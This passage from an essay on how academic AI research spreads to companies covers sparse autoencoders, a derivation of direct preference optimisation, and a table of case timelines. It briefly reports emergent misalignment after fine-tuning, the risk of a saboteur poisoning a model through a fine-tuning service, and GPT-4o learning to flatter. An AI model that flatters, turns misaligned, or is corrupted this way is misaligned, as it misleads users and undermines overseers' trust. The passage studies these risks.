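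OpenAI's researchers drew the opposite lesson from their work on emergent misalignment, where they found an answer faster with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, offer a way to reconcile these results. If researchers already know what they are looking for, such as harmful requests, they can collect examples and train a probe. If they don't, they can use a sparse autoencoder to find possibilities they hadn't thought of. The emergent misalignment study was the second kind of case, since the researchers didn't start with labelled examples of villains and sarcasm.

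*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes using sparse autoencoders to find differences between collections of documents, at between an eighth and a half of the cost of using a language model. But a hypothesis drawn from an autoencoder still needs a separate test, such as strengthening the feature and watching what the model does.

### Learning from preferences

University researchers also simplify methods developed at companies, and companies then use the simpler versions. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by showing people two short clips of the systems' behaviour and asking which was better. OpenAI later applied the idea to language models, and it became an important part of training ChatGPT to answer people.

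The usual version has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then use reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to make the chatbot write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, because it might otherwise drift into nonsense that scores well. Both stages take computing power and careful adjustment, and a poor reward model can spoil the result.

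In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could skip the separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, relies on a short piece of algebra.

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original chatbot gives answer y to some request, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. Let β set the strength of the penalty for drifting. Mathematicians already knew the best possible chatbot under these conditions:

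π(y) = π₀(y) · e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

It gives each answer its original probability, scaled up or down according to the reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can calculate it, because that would mean adding up every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β·ln Z

So a chatbot's own probabilities imply a reward for each answer. The standard model of human choice gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same request, so they have the same Z, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. If A is the answer that people preferred, the loss is

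loss = −ln σ( β·ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β·ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Everything in this formula is easy to calculate. Training the chatbot to reduce the loss makes it more likely to give answers like A and less likely to give answers like B, compared with how it started.

Suppose β is 0.5. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero. The formula predicts a 50% chance that people prefer A, and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the number inside σ becomes 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69. The predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

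Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with almost no adjustment. This appealed to university groups with few graphics chips and to companies that wanted to save money. The French company Mistral released a chat model trained with DPO in December 2023, seven months after the paper appeared. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and at the end of that year OpenAI began offering it to customers for fine-tuning its models. Companies that keep their training methods secret may have adopted it earlier or may never have used it.

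DPO makes it cheaper to train a model on people's preferences, but the model can still learn to flatter, as GPT-4o did. Companies also still rely on reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as training models to solve hard problems, where they can check answers automatically instead of asking people which of two answers they prefer.

### Do useful or threatening findings travel faster?

A simple explanation of these cases would be that companies act fastest on findings that improve a product or threaten their reputation.

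| Case | Where it began | What moved | Time to a visible response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | MIT and Microsoft Research | Error rates, with the vendors' names | 66 to 190 days | New versions of three products |
| Emergent misalignment | A team led from a non-profit | A surprising result | About four months | More research and a proposed warning system |
| Sparse autoencoders | Academic research on vision | A method, and later a researcher | About 25 years to reach language models, then eight months to reach a commercial one | A new research tool, which one company later made a lower priority |
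| Direct preference optimisation | OpenAI and DeepMind, then Stanford | A training method, then a simpler version | Six years to Stanford, then seven months back to a company | Cheaper training |

This explanation fits the changes to products fairly well. The audit embarrassed three companies, which then released better software. DPO saved money, and companies used it. TalkTuner neither obviously saves chatbot companies money nor poses much of a threat to them, and it is still uncertain whether any will adopt it.

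Product benefit and public harm explain less about how quickly companies take up findings in their research. OpenAI published its study of emergent misalignment within four months of the original finding, faster than Microsoft fixed its face-analysis software, although the finding helped no product and did OpenAI little public harm. OpenAI had some commercial interest, because a saboteur could use its fine-tuning service to corrupt a model by training it on advice that looked harmless. But its researchers also seem to have found the result fascinating, as did the Anthropic fellow working on the same problem. Sparse autoencoders spread quickly after 2023 only because researchers hoped they would be useful. Their actual usefulness mattered more later, when DeepMind's team had to decide whether to continue working on them.

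Shared tools may explain better than motives do why companies took up these findings so quickly. Betley's team had used OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI could repeat the experiment and look inside the model for the cause. DPO needed only the kind of preference data that companies had been collecting for years. A study of how a chatbot affects people's friendships would give a company much less that it could use, even if the company cared about the answer.

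The times in the table are not strictly comparable either. A company can publish a blog post sooner than it can release a new product, and the time for sparse autoencoders could be counted from the 1990s or from 2023. Most importantly, all four findings in the table had some effect, and findings that companies ignored leave no comparable record.

Suppose universities produce 200 findings about AI products, 20 of which would improve a product or threaten a company's reputation. Companies act on ten of those 20 (50%) and ten of the other 180 (about 6%). Someone who looked only at the findings companies acted on would see an even split between the two groups and might conclude that commercial motives made no difference. A set of cases chosen for other reasons could just as easily exaggerate the difference between the groups.

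To measure how often companies act on academic findings, researchers would have to choose the findings before knowing how companies responded. They could take every paper on chatbot harms from one year's conferences, have people judge how much each could help or embarrass a company, and check two years later what the companies had done. They would still miss anything a company adopted without announcing it, unless its staff were willing and allowed to tell them.
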